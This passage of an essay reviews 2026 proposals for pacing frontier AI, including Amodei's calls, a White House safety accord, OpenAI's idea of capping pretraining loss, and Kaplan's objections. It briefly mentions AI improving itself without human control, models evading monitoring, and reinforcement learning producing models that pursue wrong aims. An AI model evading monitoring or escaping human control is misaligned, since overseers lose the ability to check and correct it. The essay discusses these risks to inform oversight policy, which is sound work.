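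General promises are vaguer. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to halt. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a commitment of a sort, but Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met, and the promise doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

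His proposals for law are more concrete. They include outside evaluators who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They could notice a dangerous ability months before the public did, a warning that the power to recall a model can't provide. Whether they could act on it depends on whom they are allowed to tell and whether anyone is required to respond.

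In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objected to leaving such decisions to the industry at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company's offer to slow everyone down could also protect its lead. The offer may be sincere, but outsiders need a way to check it without relying on the company's good faith.

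At the end of September, the White House announced a voluntary AI safety accord signed by the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's companies, and by Brockman for OpenAI. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), it recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. All of these could operate before a launch, but none of the practices Deutscher describes is a promise to pause or withdraw a model. A company could follow every one of them, receive a worrying report from its auditor, and still launch the model.

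### A limit before the launch

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same.

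They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token. This average is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its loss and perplexity are lower.

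A limit on pretraining loss has the advantage of applying before there is a product to withdraw. A laboratory knows a model's loss at the end of pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a large amount of text before the laboratory trains it to be a useful assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted laboratories to stop at an agreed level of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

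Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own figures, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

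The o1 example is a particular problem for the proposal because the model's long reasoning came from the training stage that loss does not measure. Laboratories that had agreed to limit perplexity could have released o1 without violating the agreement.

Kaplan also thought a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If an agreement restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wanted laboratories to also track the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

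A developer can measure all of these in private before a release, so Kaplan's additions would not make the limit come too late, but they would make the limit harder to agree on, since laboratories would have to settle on common tests and trust one another's results. The OpenAI post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

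Even publishing the measurements can help competitors. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He is probably right about a single curve, which shows progress but not how OpenAI achieved it. Still, a steadily falling loss is the kind of evidence that persuades rivals to spend more, as o1's charts did. Laboratories could reduce the problem by giving detailed results to evaluators and publishing only whether a model is above or below the agreed level.

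Kaplan suggested combining the measures with another of Amodei's ideas, that a company should wait after finishing a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. This addresses a gap in every rule that starts at release, because a laboratory can use a model internally for months before the public sees it. By the time anyone could order a withdrawal, the model may already have helped build its successor.
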